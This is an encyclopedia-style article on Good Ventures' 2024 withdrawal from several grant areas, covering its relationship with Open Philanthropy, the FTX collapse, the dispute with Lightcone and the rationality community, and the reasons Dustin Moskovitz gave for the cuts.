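# Good Ventures' 2024 withdrawal from some grant areas and its effects on AI safety organizations

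## Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy and the groups that relied on them, to early 2024

Good Ventures is the private foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. It is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, the research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophes. In June 2024 the foundation announced that it would stop funding a few areas, which it did not name. The withdrawal affected groups around the online forum LessWrong, some AI policy work on the American right, research on whether AI systems might have experiences that matter morally, and parts of animal welfare. The sums were small relative to the foundation's budget, but some of the affected groups had few other donors. In October 2025 Good Ventures began to reopen some of these areas to funding.

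Good Ventures could matter this much because of an arrangement its founders began building in 2011, and because the only other donor with comparable ambitions both started and stopped giving in 2022.

### Who paid and who chose

Tuna left the Wall Street Journal in 2010 to work out how she and Moskovitz should give their money away, and the couple created Good Ventures in May 2011, as Arrillaga-Andreessen and Murray recount in *Good Ventures* (2015), a Stanford business school case study. That year they also met GiveWell, a charity evaluator that publishes the reasoning behind its recommendations. GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky wrote in *GiveWell and Good Ventures* (2012) that the couple meant to give away most of their net worth within their lifetimes.

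They did not hire a foundation staff to do it. Instead they worked with GiveWell to set up a separate research project, and Tuna said in a 2026 interview, Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, that they had always intended its work for other donors as well. The project started as GiveWell Labs, later took the name Open Philanthropy, and became an independent organization in June 2017, by the account of GiveWell (2017). (Since November 2025 it has called itself Coefficient Giving.)

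A grant therefore went through two organizations. Open Philanthropy's staff chose broad causes based on how important each was, how little attention others gave it, and how much funding could help. Within each cause, they looked for projects, investigated them and recommended the ones they liked. Good Ventures, which had no full-time staff, then decided whether to fund them. Alexander Berger, who became Open Philanthropy's sole chief executive in 2023, recalled that in the very early days this last step was an email to Tuna. In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, Berger (2024) stressed that Open Philanthropy only ever recommended grants and had no final control over the couple's money. The couple, however, helped govern Open Philanthropy, with Moskovitz as chair of its board and Tuna as a member.

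Good Ventures approximately never refused grant recommendations, according to a late 2024 comment by Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind LessWrong. He was replying to Luke Muehlhauser, a senior AI grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, who had defended its AI grantmaking in *lukeprog's quick takes*. Habryka was a grantee with no inside role in the process, so his word alone is not conclusive. But Muehlhauser disputed several other claims in Habryka's comment and not this one. Berger's review also supports the claim, since he wrote that staff had made some decisions autonomously in the recent past.

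Muehlhauser objected to an inference Habryka drew from the old arrangement. Habryka reasoned that if Good Ventures paid for nearly everything proposed to it, outsiders could roughly read a refusal by Open Philanthropy as its staff's judgment that the project was worse value than the ones they backed. Muehlhauser replied that this had never been true, because even the staff who worked on AI disagreed about which grants were good enough, and they did not settle it by majority vote. The distinction was hard for grantees to see. One forum commenter, Jacob Eliosoff, said Moskovitz, the foundation and Open Philanthropy had mostly looked like a single blob that the money came out of.

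### The groups that lived on the grants

Many of the recipients came out of two overlapping communities, effective altruism and the rationality community. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, such as buying malaria nets or reducing the chance of human extinction. Open Philanthropy was the largest funder of its organizations. The rationality community is the network around LessWrong, whose members care about clear reasoning and worried about the dangers of advanced AI long before most academics or politicians did. Many AI safety groups also employ people who belong to neither community.

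The AI safety groups did different kinds of work, hardly any of which produced something a customer would buy. Some, such as FAR AI, were research nonprofits that studied how to make AI systems behave as intended. Others, such as Epoch AI, measured trends in AI. Training programs brought in new people. One of them, MATS, pairs aspiring researchers with mentors and was training more than 100 a year by the time of Open Philanthropy's March 2025 annual review. Policy groups and fellowships placed people with technical knowledge close to governments. Public advocates included the Center for AI Safety, which in 2023 organized a widely reported statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Other groups provided the forums, offices and conference venues where the rest met, which people in the field call infrastructure.

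According to Good Ventures' *How do we decide what to fund?*, the foundation paid out $575 million in 2023 on Open Philanthropy's recommendations and only about $4 million on grants it found in other ways. Berger gave a higher figure for Open Philanthropy's annual giving, over $750 million. Much of the gap may arise because the foundation's total counts only payments made during 2023, not money promised that year for later payment. By either figure, most of the money had nothing to do with AI. About $155 million of the $575 million went to charities and projects that GiveWell had picked.

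AI safety was a small enough field that a modest share of that budget could dominate its funding. Open Philanthropy committed roughly $50 million to technical AI safety research in 2024, a pace it later judged too slow. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimated in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* (2024) that Open Philanthropy provided more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety, excluding government and company spending. Among the groups that Good Ventures was willing to fund, he wrote, one donor often supplied 80% of the budget. Todd was writing after the June 2024 cut, and his figures are an insider's unaudited estimates. But he had just read applications for another funder's grant round, which gave him about as good a view of these budgets as anyone outside Open Philanthropy gets.

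### A fortune to spend in a lifetime

The couple wanted to give away their fortune while they were alive. An endowed foundation can pay out a few percent a year forever, but a donor with that goal has to give faster than the remaining money grows. With a tech fortune, that can mean finding hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of good projects every year. Berger described finding enough projects to meet Good Ventures' spending targets as Open Philanthropy's central task for most of its first decade.

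Open Philanthropy recommended over $650 million in grants in 2022, by far its largest total up to then, as Berger reported in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* (2023). In the two years to March 2024 it more than doubled its staff, to about 110, and added five new program areas. The strain was greatest in the part of the organization that dealt with global catastrophic risks, chiefly AI and pandemics, where grantmaking rose more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022 while the number of program staff only doubled. Good Ventures later connected this expansion to its effort to reach a "spend-down" rate of giving.

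The assets available for grants fell by about half during 2022, mostly because Moskovitz held a great deal of stock in Meta, Facebook's parent company. Berger responded on the global health side by roughly doubling the funding bar, the minimum expected good per dollar required for a grant. By March 2024 the assets had regained half of the loss.

### The second donor

For a short time, AI safety seemed likely to have two very large funders. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, began giving through the new FTX Future Fund. It made large commitments to work on catastrophic risks, in some cases to organizations that Open Philanthropy already supported. Open Philanthropy's planners expected the Future Fund to eventually grant tens of billions of dollars in these areas, a forecast that Berger later called very wrong.

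FTX collapsed in November 2022 amid a fraud, and the Future Fund ended with it. Grantees who had hired staff or rented offices because the fund had promised them money learned that they would never receive it, or that they might have to return what they had already received. Open Philanthropy invited these groups to apply for funding and supported some of them.

With the Future Fund gone, Open Philanthropy also cut its estimate of future philanthropic spending on catastrophic risks by more than half. Where it lacks better data, it assumes that the value of a field's funding rises with the logarithm of the total. An extra dollar in a field with *x* dollars is then worth an amount proportional to 1/*x*, so halving *x* doubles the good that the next dollar can do. By this reasoning, FTX's collapse was a strong argument for Good Ventures to spend more on AI safety, and Open Philanthropy decided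 to try to roughly double its spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years.

After FTX's collapse, Open Philanthropy also raised its funding bar for catastrophic risks, partly to avoid what Berger called the "rashness and profligacy" of the FTX years, and it kept the higher bar when it decided to expand. In 2023 the expansion consisted mostly of hiring, and grants in these areas had not yet risen much. The best-known example of the higher bar's effect is Wytham Abbey, a country house near Oxford. Open Philanthropy had funded its purchase as a conference venue when FTX's commitments made money seem plentiful. By early 2024 it had concluded that the same grant would no longer meet its bar, and it asked the charity that owned the house to sell it.

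Funding from sources other than Good Ventures was much smaller. The main alternative for many groups was the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grant process funded mostly by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The 2024 round that Todd worked on gave out a little over $19 million.

### Who was responsible for the dependence

The people involved argued about this in public only after the June 2024 announcement, on the Effective Altruism Forum. Moskovitz took part but has since deleted his account, according to the notes to *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, a podcast episode that Timothy Telleen-Lawton co-hosted. His comments now appear without a name, but the people replying to him call him Dustin.

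Habryka largely blamed Open Philanthropy for how centralized the funding had become. He said that he had worked for years on projects meant to bring in more funders, and that Open Philanthropy had declined to pay for them and repeatedly discouraged him from doing them. He had in mind SFF and Lightspeed Grants. He told Austin Chen of the funding platform Manifund, in *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, that he had built the S-process for SFF, in which evaluators rank projects and donors choose whose rankings to back. Lightcone ran Lightspeed Grants in 2023 with a starting budget of $5 million, mainly from Tallinn. About 600 applicants asked for a total of some $150 million. Habryka picked out $15 million to $20 million of grants that he thought worth making, and guessed that with more time he would have found another $5 million to $10 million. He expected the round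 to give out only $5 million to $10 million, which he called a quite small fraction of what deserved funding.

Another commenter found the complaint odd because Tallinn was already a willing and independent donor, and it seemed natural for him to fund the system for giving away his own money. If Open Philanthropy had paid, the commenter said, the result would have looked like one more program that depended on Good Ventures, unless the money had come as an endowment that Open Philanthropy could not later take back.

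Habryka replied that he had asked only for the costs of building and running Lightspeed, not for the money it would distribute. Its purpose was to let donors other than Tallinn take part. This answers much of the objection, because a modest grant for software and staff could in principle have attracted money from people who had never heard of Good Ventures. It is unclear whether such donors existed in 2023, and nobody in the exchange named any who had stayed away for lack of such a grant. Habryka conceded that leaving Tallinn to cover the costs was "not a crazy decision".

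He put more weight on the discouragement, for which the evidence is thinner. He has direct knowledge of the refusal. About 14 months earlier, after six months of delay and without having asked what Lightspeed would cost, Open Philanthropy had told him that it would fund none of Lightcone's projects except LessWrong. But he had gathered the wider message, that this work was a waste of time, mostly from casual conversations with Open Philanthropy's staff and people close to them. He may be right, but this is one side's memory of those conversations, and he was an applicant who had been turned down.

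Moskovitz could not confirm or deny it because, he said, he did not work out of Open Philanthropy's office. He said he was sorry to hear that its staff "may have" dissuaded Habryka, agreed that a single dominant funder was bad for these causes, and accepted "a good deal of responsibility" for the time lost. He said FTX had felt like the beginning of a plurality of funders. When a participant said it had been a mistake to treat two funders as enough, he replied that he had sensed momentum toward more donors but no longer did. He had also once suggested an endowment for an independent grantmaker himself, but Open Philanthropy's staff talked him out of it, arguing that critics would hold him responsible for its grants anyway.

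Others spread the blame more widely. One commenter said that senior figures in effective altruism had bet everything on two funders. The commenter also regretted having personally discouraged people from "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job in order to donate. Another pointed out that grants in the field usually cover only a project's costs, leaving no time or budget to look for other donors.

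Open Philanthropy had wanted to serve many donors from the start, and said this was a large part of why it was independent of Good Ventures. Its own account of its history suggests that it put off working with other donors because it planned to get Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's giving up to speed first, rather than out of hostility to rivals. Charities that relied on Good Ventures in 2023 did so before Open Philanthropy began working with other donors at scale. That happened in 2024, when other donors supplied about 15% of the money it raised or directed.

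### Early 2024

By then Tuna and Moskovitz were taking a closer interest in Open Philanthropy's work. Habryka, an outside observer, dates the change to between mid-2023 and early 2024. In March 2024 Berger wrote that he was working with the couple more than before, that Tuna in particular wanted to engage more, and that some decisions his staff would recently have made alone would now reflect the couple's views. He welcomed this and expected them to keep giving his staff's advice a great deal of weight. He also planned that year to find Open Philanthropy "a little more independence" from the effective altruism community, whose brand it could not control and did not want to.

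## The June 2024 announcement and the areas it covered

Three months after Berger's March 2024 review, the couple made a large decision without deferring to his staff. He posted their statement to the Effective Altruism Forum on June 14. In it, Good Ventures announced that it was leaving "a handful of sub-causes". A sub-cause is one part of a grant program, or focus area. For example, the welfare of farmed shrimp is a sub-cause within the farm animal welfare focus area.

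The sub-causes together made up less than 5% of the foundation's annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area, so no whole program would close. The foundation still planned to give more in its existing focus areas, but in the near term it would no longer expand into new causes "by default". It had already told the grantees who were immediately affected. It apologized to them and wrote that the decision did not reflect the value of their work. It also took responsibility for the decision and said Open Philanthropy's staff had not made it. It said it made the cut because its leaders had stretched themselves too thin, and people were soon arguing about whether that was the real reason.

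In *An update from Good Ventures*, the post that carried the statement, Berger (2024) named one area that Good Ventures did not plan to fund, research on digital minds (AI systems or simulated minds that might have interests that matter morally). His staff had wanted to explore this research, and he asked other interested donors to get in touch. He also called the reliance on one funder a structural risk, especially in work on catastrophic risks. He argued that more donors would directly make these fields more stable and would also reduce the time and energy Good Ventures had to spend on being such a dominant funder. Open Philanthropy would therefore start working with other donors sooner than planned.

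Beyond the sub-causes, Berger's post also said that Open Philanthropy would set a higher bar for any grant that might use up Good Ventures' limited "bandwidth", so its program staff would face more constraints in general. A commenter, Nathan Young, asked whether this meant that Open Philanthropy could no longer do what it thought most effective. Berger answered that individual staff had never been able to approve grants on their own, and that he and they would now face somewhat more constraints. Habryka, unsatisfied, predicted that a survey of the staff would find them expecting a huge shift and the loss of a non-trivial share of their most valuable grants. Berger agreed with "non-trivial" and called "huge" a judgment call. His concession is better evidence than the 5% figure of what Open Philanthropy thought it was losing, because a share of dollars does not measure how good the lost grants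 would have been.

### How much money was involved

Good Ventures did not say which year's giving it meant. If it meant 2023, the last full year before the announcement, the sub-causes had been receiving less than about $29 million a year (5% of what Good Ventures paid out in 2023), and possibly much less.

The 5% covers only money that Good Ventures was already giving. If Good Ventures had never funded a digital minds program, declining to start one added nothing to that figure. The figure also excludes any other grants that staff would have proposed later but now would not.

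A grant that was small for Good Ventures could still make up much of a charity's budget. Wild Animal Initiative, a nonprofit that supports research on the welfare of wild animals, described its funding in *Update on the wild animal welfare funding landscape* (2024). Open Philanthropy gave it $2 million a year, about half of its budget but only about 0.35% of what Good Ventures paid out in 2023.

Other organizations depended on Open Philanthropy even more. In November 2024 a forum user started a thread to collect grantees' experiences, *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* (2024). The Shrimp Welfare Project, which buys equipment to stun shrimp before slaughter, reported there that Open Philanthropy supplied 80% to 90% of its funding.

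### Which areas Good Ventures left

Neither Good Ventures nor Open Philanthropy published a list of the affected areas. When someone asked for one under Berger's post, another commenter listed the ones they knew of: wild animal welfare, all work on invertebrates including farmed shrimp, digital minds, and gene editing. The commenter thought the list was nearly complete for animals but initially gave no source. Grantees later confirmed much of it. Kieran Greig of Rethink Priorities, a research organization, wrote that Good Ventures had withdrawn from work on farmed invertebrates and wild animals. He also estimated, speculatively, that the shift had cost his organization significant funding for work on digital sentience.

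Habryka gave the longest list, in a LessWrong comment. He separated the areas he said he knew about from areas where Open Philanthropy had no active program and he only guessed that most grants were impossible. In December 2024, Todd published a list using what he called his own categories. The head of Leaf, which runs programs for teenagers, reported a further exclusion in the November thread. Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy, described the restriction on conservative AI policy more narrowly than Habryka had.

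| Area | Who said so, and what they could know | State of the funding |
|---|---|---|
| Digital minds | Berger, directly, as chief executive; Greig, as a grantee | Never begun as a focus area, according to Berger; some existing money lost, in Greig's estimate |
| Wild animal welfare | An unnamed commenter; Wild Animal Initiative, directly, as a grantee | Stopped once current grants ended |
| Shrimp, insects and other invertebrates | The same commenter; Greig and the Shrimp Welfare Project, directly, as grantees | Stopped once current grants ended, at least for the Shrimp Welfare Project |
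| The rationality community | Habryka, directly for Lightcone; Moskovitz, directly, as the donor; Todd, from outside | Stopped |
| Right-of-center AI policy | Habryka, from talking to staff; Todd, from outside; Muehlhauser, directly | Stopped for "many" Republican-leaning think tanks (Todd); declined for some kinds of advocacy (Muehlhauser) |
| Outreach to high-school students | The head of Leaf, directly, as an affected group; Todd, from outside | Stopped |
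| Human genetic engineering and reproductive technology | Habryka, who did not say how he knew | Excluded, according to Habryka; unclear whether any grants had existed |
| Regulation of explosive, AI-driven growth | Todd, from outside | Stopped, according to Todd |
| Macrostrategy, or research on humanity's long-run future | Habryka, guessing | Thought unlikely |
| Broad public communication about AI | Habryka, guessing | Thought unlikely unless it closely matched Open Philanthropy's goals |
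| Acausal trade, a theory of cooperation between agents that cannot communicate | Habryka, guessing | Thought unlikely |

There is good evidence that the withdrawal covered wild animals, invertebrates and the rationality community, because a grantee or the donor himself spoke about each of them. The evidence for digital minds is also good, though Berger described the subject as one Good Ventures had declined to start funding, while Todd listed it among those it had stopped funding. They could both be right if other programs had paid for a little of this research, which would also fit Greig's account.

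Habryka's guess about macrostrategy gained some support in October 2025, when Good Ventures partly reopened and Open Philanthropy named macrostrategy as one of the smaller areas where the foundation would now consider doing more. Nobody with direct knowledge confirmed his guesses about public communication or acausal trade.

The two mentions of gene editing probably refer to different things. The commenter who knew the animal side added that they did not know the position on gene editing "for humans, like for malaria", which suggests that the original entry meant editing animals. Habryka meant human genetics. It is also unclear whether the Good Ventures decision ended funding for high-school outreach. Todd thought that it had, and Leaf's head reported the change in a thread about the decision, but attributed it to an Open Philanthropy policy against community-building grants aimed at minors,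 which may have had a separate origin.

Todd's second list covered work that Good Ventures was not funding, or not fully funding, for reasons unrelated to the June decision. Many think tanks outside the United States did not want to appear influenced by an American organization. Foundations cannot contribute to political campaigns. Open Philanthropy had judged most work on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems, to be below its funding bar. These gaps are easy to mistake for part of the June withdrawal, especially for a group without a grant.

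No list included a sub-cause in global health. Good Ventures may not have dropped any, but the people making the lists mostly worked on animals or AI, and Habryka said he knew less about global health. Good Ventures was leaving some animal work, but a commenter who seemed familiar with the budget said that the total for farm animal welfare was not changing and that the money would go to other work in the same program.

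### Leaving an area or refusing a group

Good Ventures said it would stop funding certain kinds of work. Habryka thought the rule was different in practice, and the difference matters a great deal to any group that does more than one kind of work.

A charity that works mainly on chickens and a little on insects would lose only its insect funding if its funder left insect welfare. If the funder instead refused to support any group associated with insect welfare, the charity would lose all of that funder's money, however good its work on chickens. A charity that does no insect work yet might receive $1 million a year from the same funder and be offered $50,000 by someone else to study insects. A funder that had simply left the area would have no reason to object. But if the funder judged groups by association, accepting the offer would put the $1 million at risk, and it would be sensible to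 decline.

Habryka called the actual policy a "blacklist". By his account, a group associated with certain ideas, identities or causes could not get money from Open Philanthropy, no matter how cost-effective its other work was. His first example was his own organization, Lightcone, which was apparently ineligible even though it worked on AI safety, an area Good Ventures still wanted to fund. He also named SPARC and ESPR, which teach talented teenagers, and groups building the AI safety and rationality communities in the Czech Republic.

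In a comment under Berger's post, he described his understanding of the policy as "admittedly very limited" and said it came from an email he had received and from what he had heard secondhand. Later, on LessWrong, he wrote that multiple Open Philanthropy staff members had confirmed to him that the policy was more like a blacklist, though there might be occasional exceptions for groups that did only a small amount of the excluded work. He did not name them, but guessed that they would be willing to confirm it to the person he was writing to.

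Moskovitz did not really contest the description. He replied that he had first tried "to take a scalpel to the problem", but could not connect his impressions of grants when he approved them with how they later turned out. He also said he could not know all the grantees or escape responsibility for them, so "broad strokes were pragmatically needed" to drop the priorities causing trouble. He wrote that he no longer wanted to be responsible for the rationality community, even if funding it seemed to do good on balance.

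Habryka thanked him for the clarification. He said Berger's post could have been clearer about the blacklist side of the policy, though he would not have called it lying. He was harsher on LessWrong, where he called the talk of leaving cause areas quite misleading.

Moskovitz's reply largely confirms that any association with the rationality community was disqualifying, since he was talking about a community and not a type of research. The evidence is weaker for the other areas. SPARC and ESPR teach teenagers, so an ordinary decision to stop funding high-school outreach would have excluded them too. AI Impacts, a research group interested in AI sentience, had received Open Philanthropy funding fairly recently when Habryka wrote about it, and he said only that he would not be very surprised to see the funding end. For animals and digital minds, the same claim therefore depends mostly on statements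 by the unnamed staff members. They were well placed to know, but their statements are secondhand, and even in Habryka's retelling they allowed for exceptions.

### Groups that still had funding

A policy like this can affect groups that never lose a grant. Habryka said he had heard "a bunch of stories" from organizations that Open Philanthropy had hinted to, pretty strongly, that they might lose all their funding if they started any work in one of these areas. He didn't name the organizations, which is understandable if they still depended on the money, but it means outsiders can't check the stories.

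He thought much of the pressure was unspoken. He wrote that Open Philanthropy would never directly tell a group to avoid controversy, partly because the request itself could become embarrassing, but that groups that failed to take the hint would receive less money or none. According to the podcast post *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, he believed the caution would reach beyond the excluded areas because Open Philanthropy's employees had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. A project therefore had to be not only safe for the donors' reputation but obviously so. The host, who wrote the summary, warned that the episode was pretty one-sided.

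Moskovitz reminded Habryka that Open Philanthropy's staff did not all think alike, and that many of them surely agreed with Habryka and wanted to keep working with him. But he trusted Habryka's sense of what those people felt over his own, so he accepted that there was "empirically a chilling effect from my decisions". He said he had not intended it and would try to reduce it. Habryka offered to send him examples as they came up.

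Moskovitz's comment was generous, coming in the middle of an argument, but it adds little evidence because he was explicitly relying on Habryka's reading of the staff. It would help to have an account from a group that dropped or avoided a project to protect its funding. None came forward in these exchanges, but any such group would have had good reason to keep quiet.

### Complaints about secrecy and notice

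Berger's post named only one of the affected areas, digital minds. One commenter pointed out that a potential donor to insect or wild animal welfare could not learn from the post that those fields were losing a funder. Another wanted to know which grants Open Philanthropy's staff would have recommended without the new policy, because the commenter and other donors might want to fund them. A third sympathized with the couple but was disappointed in Open Philanthropy. This commenter wrote that it had once seemed to try hard to be straightforward, but that its public writing now seemed carefully crafted to be defensible "while only saying true things".

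A commenter in the later discussion of Muehlhauser's post made the strongest practical argument for a list. The commenter granted that a donor may decline to fund whatever conflicts with its values, but argued that when one donor matters this much to a field, people need to know which areas that donor won't fund. Someone who cares about one of those areas might do more good by earning to give, and someone about to leave a career to work in one should know beforehand that the largest funder will not support that work.

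There was also confusion about whether Open Philanthropy had given up on the excluded areas. An anonymous user called conflictaverse had heard that managers told staff "we are not doing XYZ anymore" instead of telling them to look for another donor. Berger replied that Open Philanthropy was open to funding these areas with a new donor, and that he had invited such donors twice in his post. The user answered that former grantees had described something different. Berger knew the policy and the user's information was secondhand, but they could both be right if some staff were working from a stricter version of the policy.

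Moskovitz, the donor, wrote that he was withholding details because additional information gave people more to attack, and that he would "choose to be less legible instead". He later said he meant attacks from effective altruists. He may have been right that a list would start a fight over each entry, but without one, according to Moskovitz, people debated which areas the decision covered, both in the comments and in his private messages.

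A published rule would have made one exchange in the November thread much shorter. A commenter quoted Habryka's claim that Open Philanthropy did not want to fund policy work even slightly right of center. Someone replied, "This is false", and offered no evidence. Habryka objected that he had explained his reasons at length and could do nothing with a bare contradiction.

Some of the affected charities preferred secrecy too. The Navigation Fund, a newer foundation, agreed to temporarily replace Open Philanthropy's funding for several animal groups but did not name them publicly. A commenter under Wild Animal Initiative's update wrote that, as far as they knew, at least one charity thought being named would put its reputation at risk. The commenter added that readers could roughly identify the charities by looking for groups that had recurring grants from the farm animal program in 2023 but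 did not work on farmed vertebrates.

Berger had apologized to grantees for a "negative surprise", and a commenter called Jason worried that this meant the money was ending too quickly. He argued that a funder whose past grants have shaped a field should leave it patiently, particularly when its reasons have little to do with the quality of the work, though he did not think a funder owes anyone permanent support. He compared the situation to mass layoffs, for which American rules require more notice because many people are then looking for the same kind of job at once. Charities that lose the same funder similarly compete for the few remaining donors.

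The three animal groups whose funding end dates are known had at least 14 months between the announcement and the end of their funding. Open Philanthropy's funding for New York University's Wild Animal Welfare Program ran until August 2025, the Shrimp Welfare Project's grant until the end of 2025, and Wild Animal Initiative's until June 30, 2026. Wild Animal Initiative still thought in late 2024 that it would probably have to cut its budget by about 40%, mostly by giving less to academic researchers. Apart from Open Philanthropy, it knew of only one funder, The Navigation Fund, that could give on a similar scale and had any interest in its work.

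## The reasons Good Ventures gave and the dispute over them

Good Ventures wrote that it was making the cut because each new cause and sub-cause took its leaders significant time and energy, which its earlier planning hadn't allowed for. It now wanted fewer strategies, limited to those its leaders had time for and felt "more bought in" on. It admitted that it was very likely passing up significant opportunities to do good.

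Nearly all the other evidence about the reasons comes from Moskovitz, who spent hours answering critics under Berger's post. He gave several reasons, often more than one in the same comment, and objected when readers reduced them to one. The thread no longer identifies him as the author, but a copy of his forum profile lists many of these comments, so there is little doubt that he wrote them. He was speaking for himself, and Tuna may have weighed the reasons differently.

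### Time, energy and conviction

Open Philanthropy's staff found and checked the grants, so it isn't obvious why a small one would take much of the donors' attention. One commenter asked why digital minds took up so much more of it than technical AI safety did. The commenter said that "limited capacity" sounded like a euphemism, and asked why the donors didn't just say so if they weren't convinced that some areas were worth funding. Habryka guessed that the phrase meant the donors didn't think the work was valuable and that Open Philanthropy had no time to convince them.

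Moskovitz rejected that guess, replying that he generally believed all of the areas were valuable, at least in expectation. He wrote that he put some energy into nearly every cause area, that this energy was finite, and that he found it harder to give where he lacked conviction. He gave insect welfare as an example. After thinking about it for a long time, he still wasn't persuaded that helping insects was a better choice than helping chickens, cows or pigs, though he thought he could be persuaded. The sums were small, but the farm animal program kept adding areas like this one. He would have much preferred to see someone who felt strongly about insects "take the wheel".

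The critics were therefore partly right about the euphemism. The insect example is a disagreement about priorities, which the official statement had described in milder words. But disagreement doesn't explain why he stopped in 2024, because for years he had been funding things he doubted. By his account he had deferred "for a really long time, until it became too much". As the foundation expanded, each new area had more of this problem, which he had not foreseen. In another comment he said that money had come to feel almost infinite, and that he and his colleagues had assumed everything else was too.

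Moskovitz also said that Good Ventures chose what to drop by looking for areas that combined "low conviction" with the "highest pain potential". These two criteria together explain why it could keep funding AI safety, which caused a lot of pain but which he believed in. He said that the foundation would still fund "a lot of weird things".

This rule was awkward for grantees because they could not observe how convinced or how tired the donor was. A charity could do better work every year without changing either. Some of the donor's pain also came from the people he was funding, and he described the attitude in effective altruism communities as "give an inch, fight a mile".

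### Politics, and responsibility for what the money buys

2024 was a US presidential election year, and Moskovitz listed "anxiety about potential retribution from our national political work" among his non-financial costs. He called the work a stressful side hustle, said it was arguably not effective altruism at all, and had hoped it wouldn't recur.

He gave this as an example of a burden in an area where he did have conviction, unlike insects. It bears on the cut because it drew on the same limited energy. He didn't say it was a reason for dropping particular areas, such as AI policy on the right. He also didn't say who might retaliate or how.

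Moskovitz also said he cared about what he was responsible for, and complained that everyone else had framed the debate as one about reputation. He wanted "agency over our grants", and did not want to wake up to "somebody I personally loathe getting platformed" and then discover that he had paid for it.

One commenter suggested that Moskovitz was acting as a virtue ethicist, someone who cares about acting well and owning the consequences as well as the total amount of good done. On this reading, he was cutting areas because he believed in doing fewer things well. Habryka doubted this and thought Moskovitz's comments were mostly about concrete downsides, such as lost political capital and the burden of defending grants he did not endorse. Moskovitz replied that endorsement described only part of what was going on.

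Another commenter asked why the couple, having delegated choosing grants to Open Philanthropy, couldn't delegate the worry too. The commenter speculated that Open Philanthropy's staff might look for the best individual grants without taking enough responsibility for how the money changed a field, leaving that responsibility with the donors.

Moskovitz was blunter in a reply to Habryka, who had urged him to let Open Philanthropy judge whether Lightcone's work helped with AI risk. He wrote that he had disagreed with the outcomes of grants too often to trust people by default, and that "Empirically, I don't sufficiently trust OPs judgement either." This distrust helps explain his complaint about time. A donor who doesn't trust his advisers has to look into each grant himself instead of relying on their recommendations, or stop funding that kind of grant, and Moskovitz said he didn't have time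 to look.

### Decoupling and the Manifest festival

He didn't say whose platform he had paid for. But he had long quarreled with the rationality community over decoupling, which means judging someone's ideas or work on one subject apart from their other views. For example, a conference organizer who decouples might invite a skilled forecaster to talk about forecasting despite finding the forecaster's politics repellent.

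Moskovitz thought that this had become "a kind of purity test". He said the community welcomed people with the most fringe opinions so long as they held at least one view that was both true and contrarian. He said he wasn't pure enough to follow the community in this, and preferred to concentrate on the true and contrarian views he thought most important. In his view, rationalists who wanted complete freedom in how they spent money should find funders who sincerely believed in their approach.

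Habryka agreed that rationalists decouple heavily, but said that refusing to dismiss someone's work on one topic was very different from inviting that person into the community, which he described as extremely selective about whom it gave lasting respect. He said he did not want carte blanche and wanted Moskovitz to judge him by his effect on AI risk. He also argued that any platform that works properly will carry people its creators despise. He had found many people on LessWrong despicable himself, but saw his job as letting others form their own beliefs about them.

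Nathan Young, who had earlier questioned Berger, thought that LessWrong was about as edgy as the Effective Altruism Forum, and that neither was very edgy. He guessed that Moskovitz might be thinking of Richard Hanania, a political writer, and Manifest, a festival about prediction markets, which let people bet on future events. Manifest took place in early June 2024 at Lighthaven, Lightcone's conference venue in Berkeley. Young considered it no more a rationalist event than an effective altruist one.

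Moskovitz replied that rationalists were "the force that actively makes room for it", even in what he called "guest" spaces. He cited a forum post from the week before as a stark example, without naming it. He may have meant *My experience at the recently controversial conference/festival on prediction markets* (2024), a critical account by an attendee of Manifest and two related events. The attendee called all three "rationalist-adjacent" and noted that many of the same people went to each, which fits Moskovitz's view of who was responsible. The attendee also noted an overlap with the main effective altruism conferences, which fits Young's view.

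The organizers replied to their critics in *Why so many racists at Manifest* (2024). They acknowledged inviting "a handful of controversial speakers" and reported that feedback form respondents gave an average of 9.0 out of 10 when asked if they would recommend the festival to a friend. The score is a weak answer to the complaint because the form could not reach anyone who stayed away because of the guest list.

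On June 16 the Guardian reported that events at Lighthaven had given a platform to prominent people linked to scientific racism. One defender of the festival called the article a smear full of factual errors and said the Guardian had corrected one of them. Another forum user agreed that the journalists had got basic facts wrong, but was frustrated that people were discussing the errors and hardly mentioning the allegation about speakers and attendees, which nobody had challenged.

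The article cannot have caused the cut, because Good Ventures had announced the cut two days before the article appeared. Manifest probably didn't cause it either, since the festival ended only days before the announcement, by which time Good Ventures had told the affected grantees. Moskovitz also described a problem that had grown over time, so the festival is better seen as an example of what he objected to.

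Some people welcomed Moskovitz's withdrawal. A forum commenter wrote in 2025 that the more influence the LessWrong subculture had over effective altruism, the less they wanted to be part of it. The commenter thought a break would be good for Moskovitz, Good Ventures and probably the movement. In 2024, another participant made a gentler case, unrelated to anyone's views on race. They wrote that it seemed healthy for projects to be funded by people who wholeheartedly believed in them, and that the best of the dropped projects would probably find such funders, though some great ones might get hurt along the way. Moskovitz similarly predicted that a rationality community with better-matched funders would be "more coherent and robust".

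The case for distance depends mostly on people who leave a movement, or never join it, because of who else is associated with it. Some surely do, but others joined because they could discuss strange ideas there without getting into trouble, and nobody in the dispute had counted either group. Moskovitz's own position did not depend on the size of either group. He wrote that he could not control which norms effective altruists chose, "but I can control whether I fuel it".

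His remedy was also a refusal to decouple, because it ended funding for everything Lightcone did, including its work on AI safety, whatever he might have thought of that work by itself.

### What he said about reputation

As part of his guess about the euphemism, Habryka also suspected that the couple had strong opinions about things that would damage their public reputation or were "weird" in a way that might harm them further. Moskovitz replied that this was "basically right", but that he thought the harm also extended to the effective altruism movement and its brand. He gave digital minds as an example. He wrote that funding that work would encourage the idea that people who worry about AI safety are mainly worried about machines becoming conscious, as in the *Terminator* films, when AI could cause a catastrophe in many other ways.

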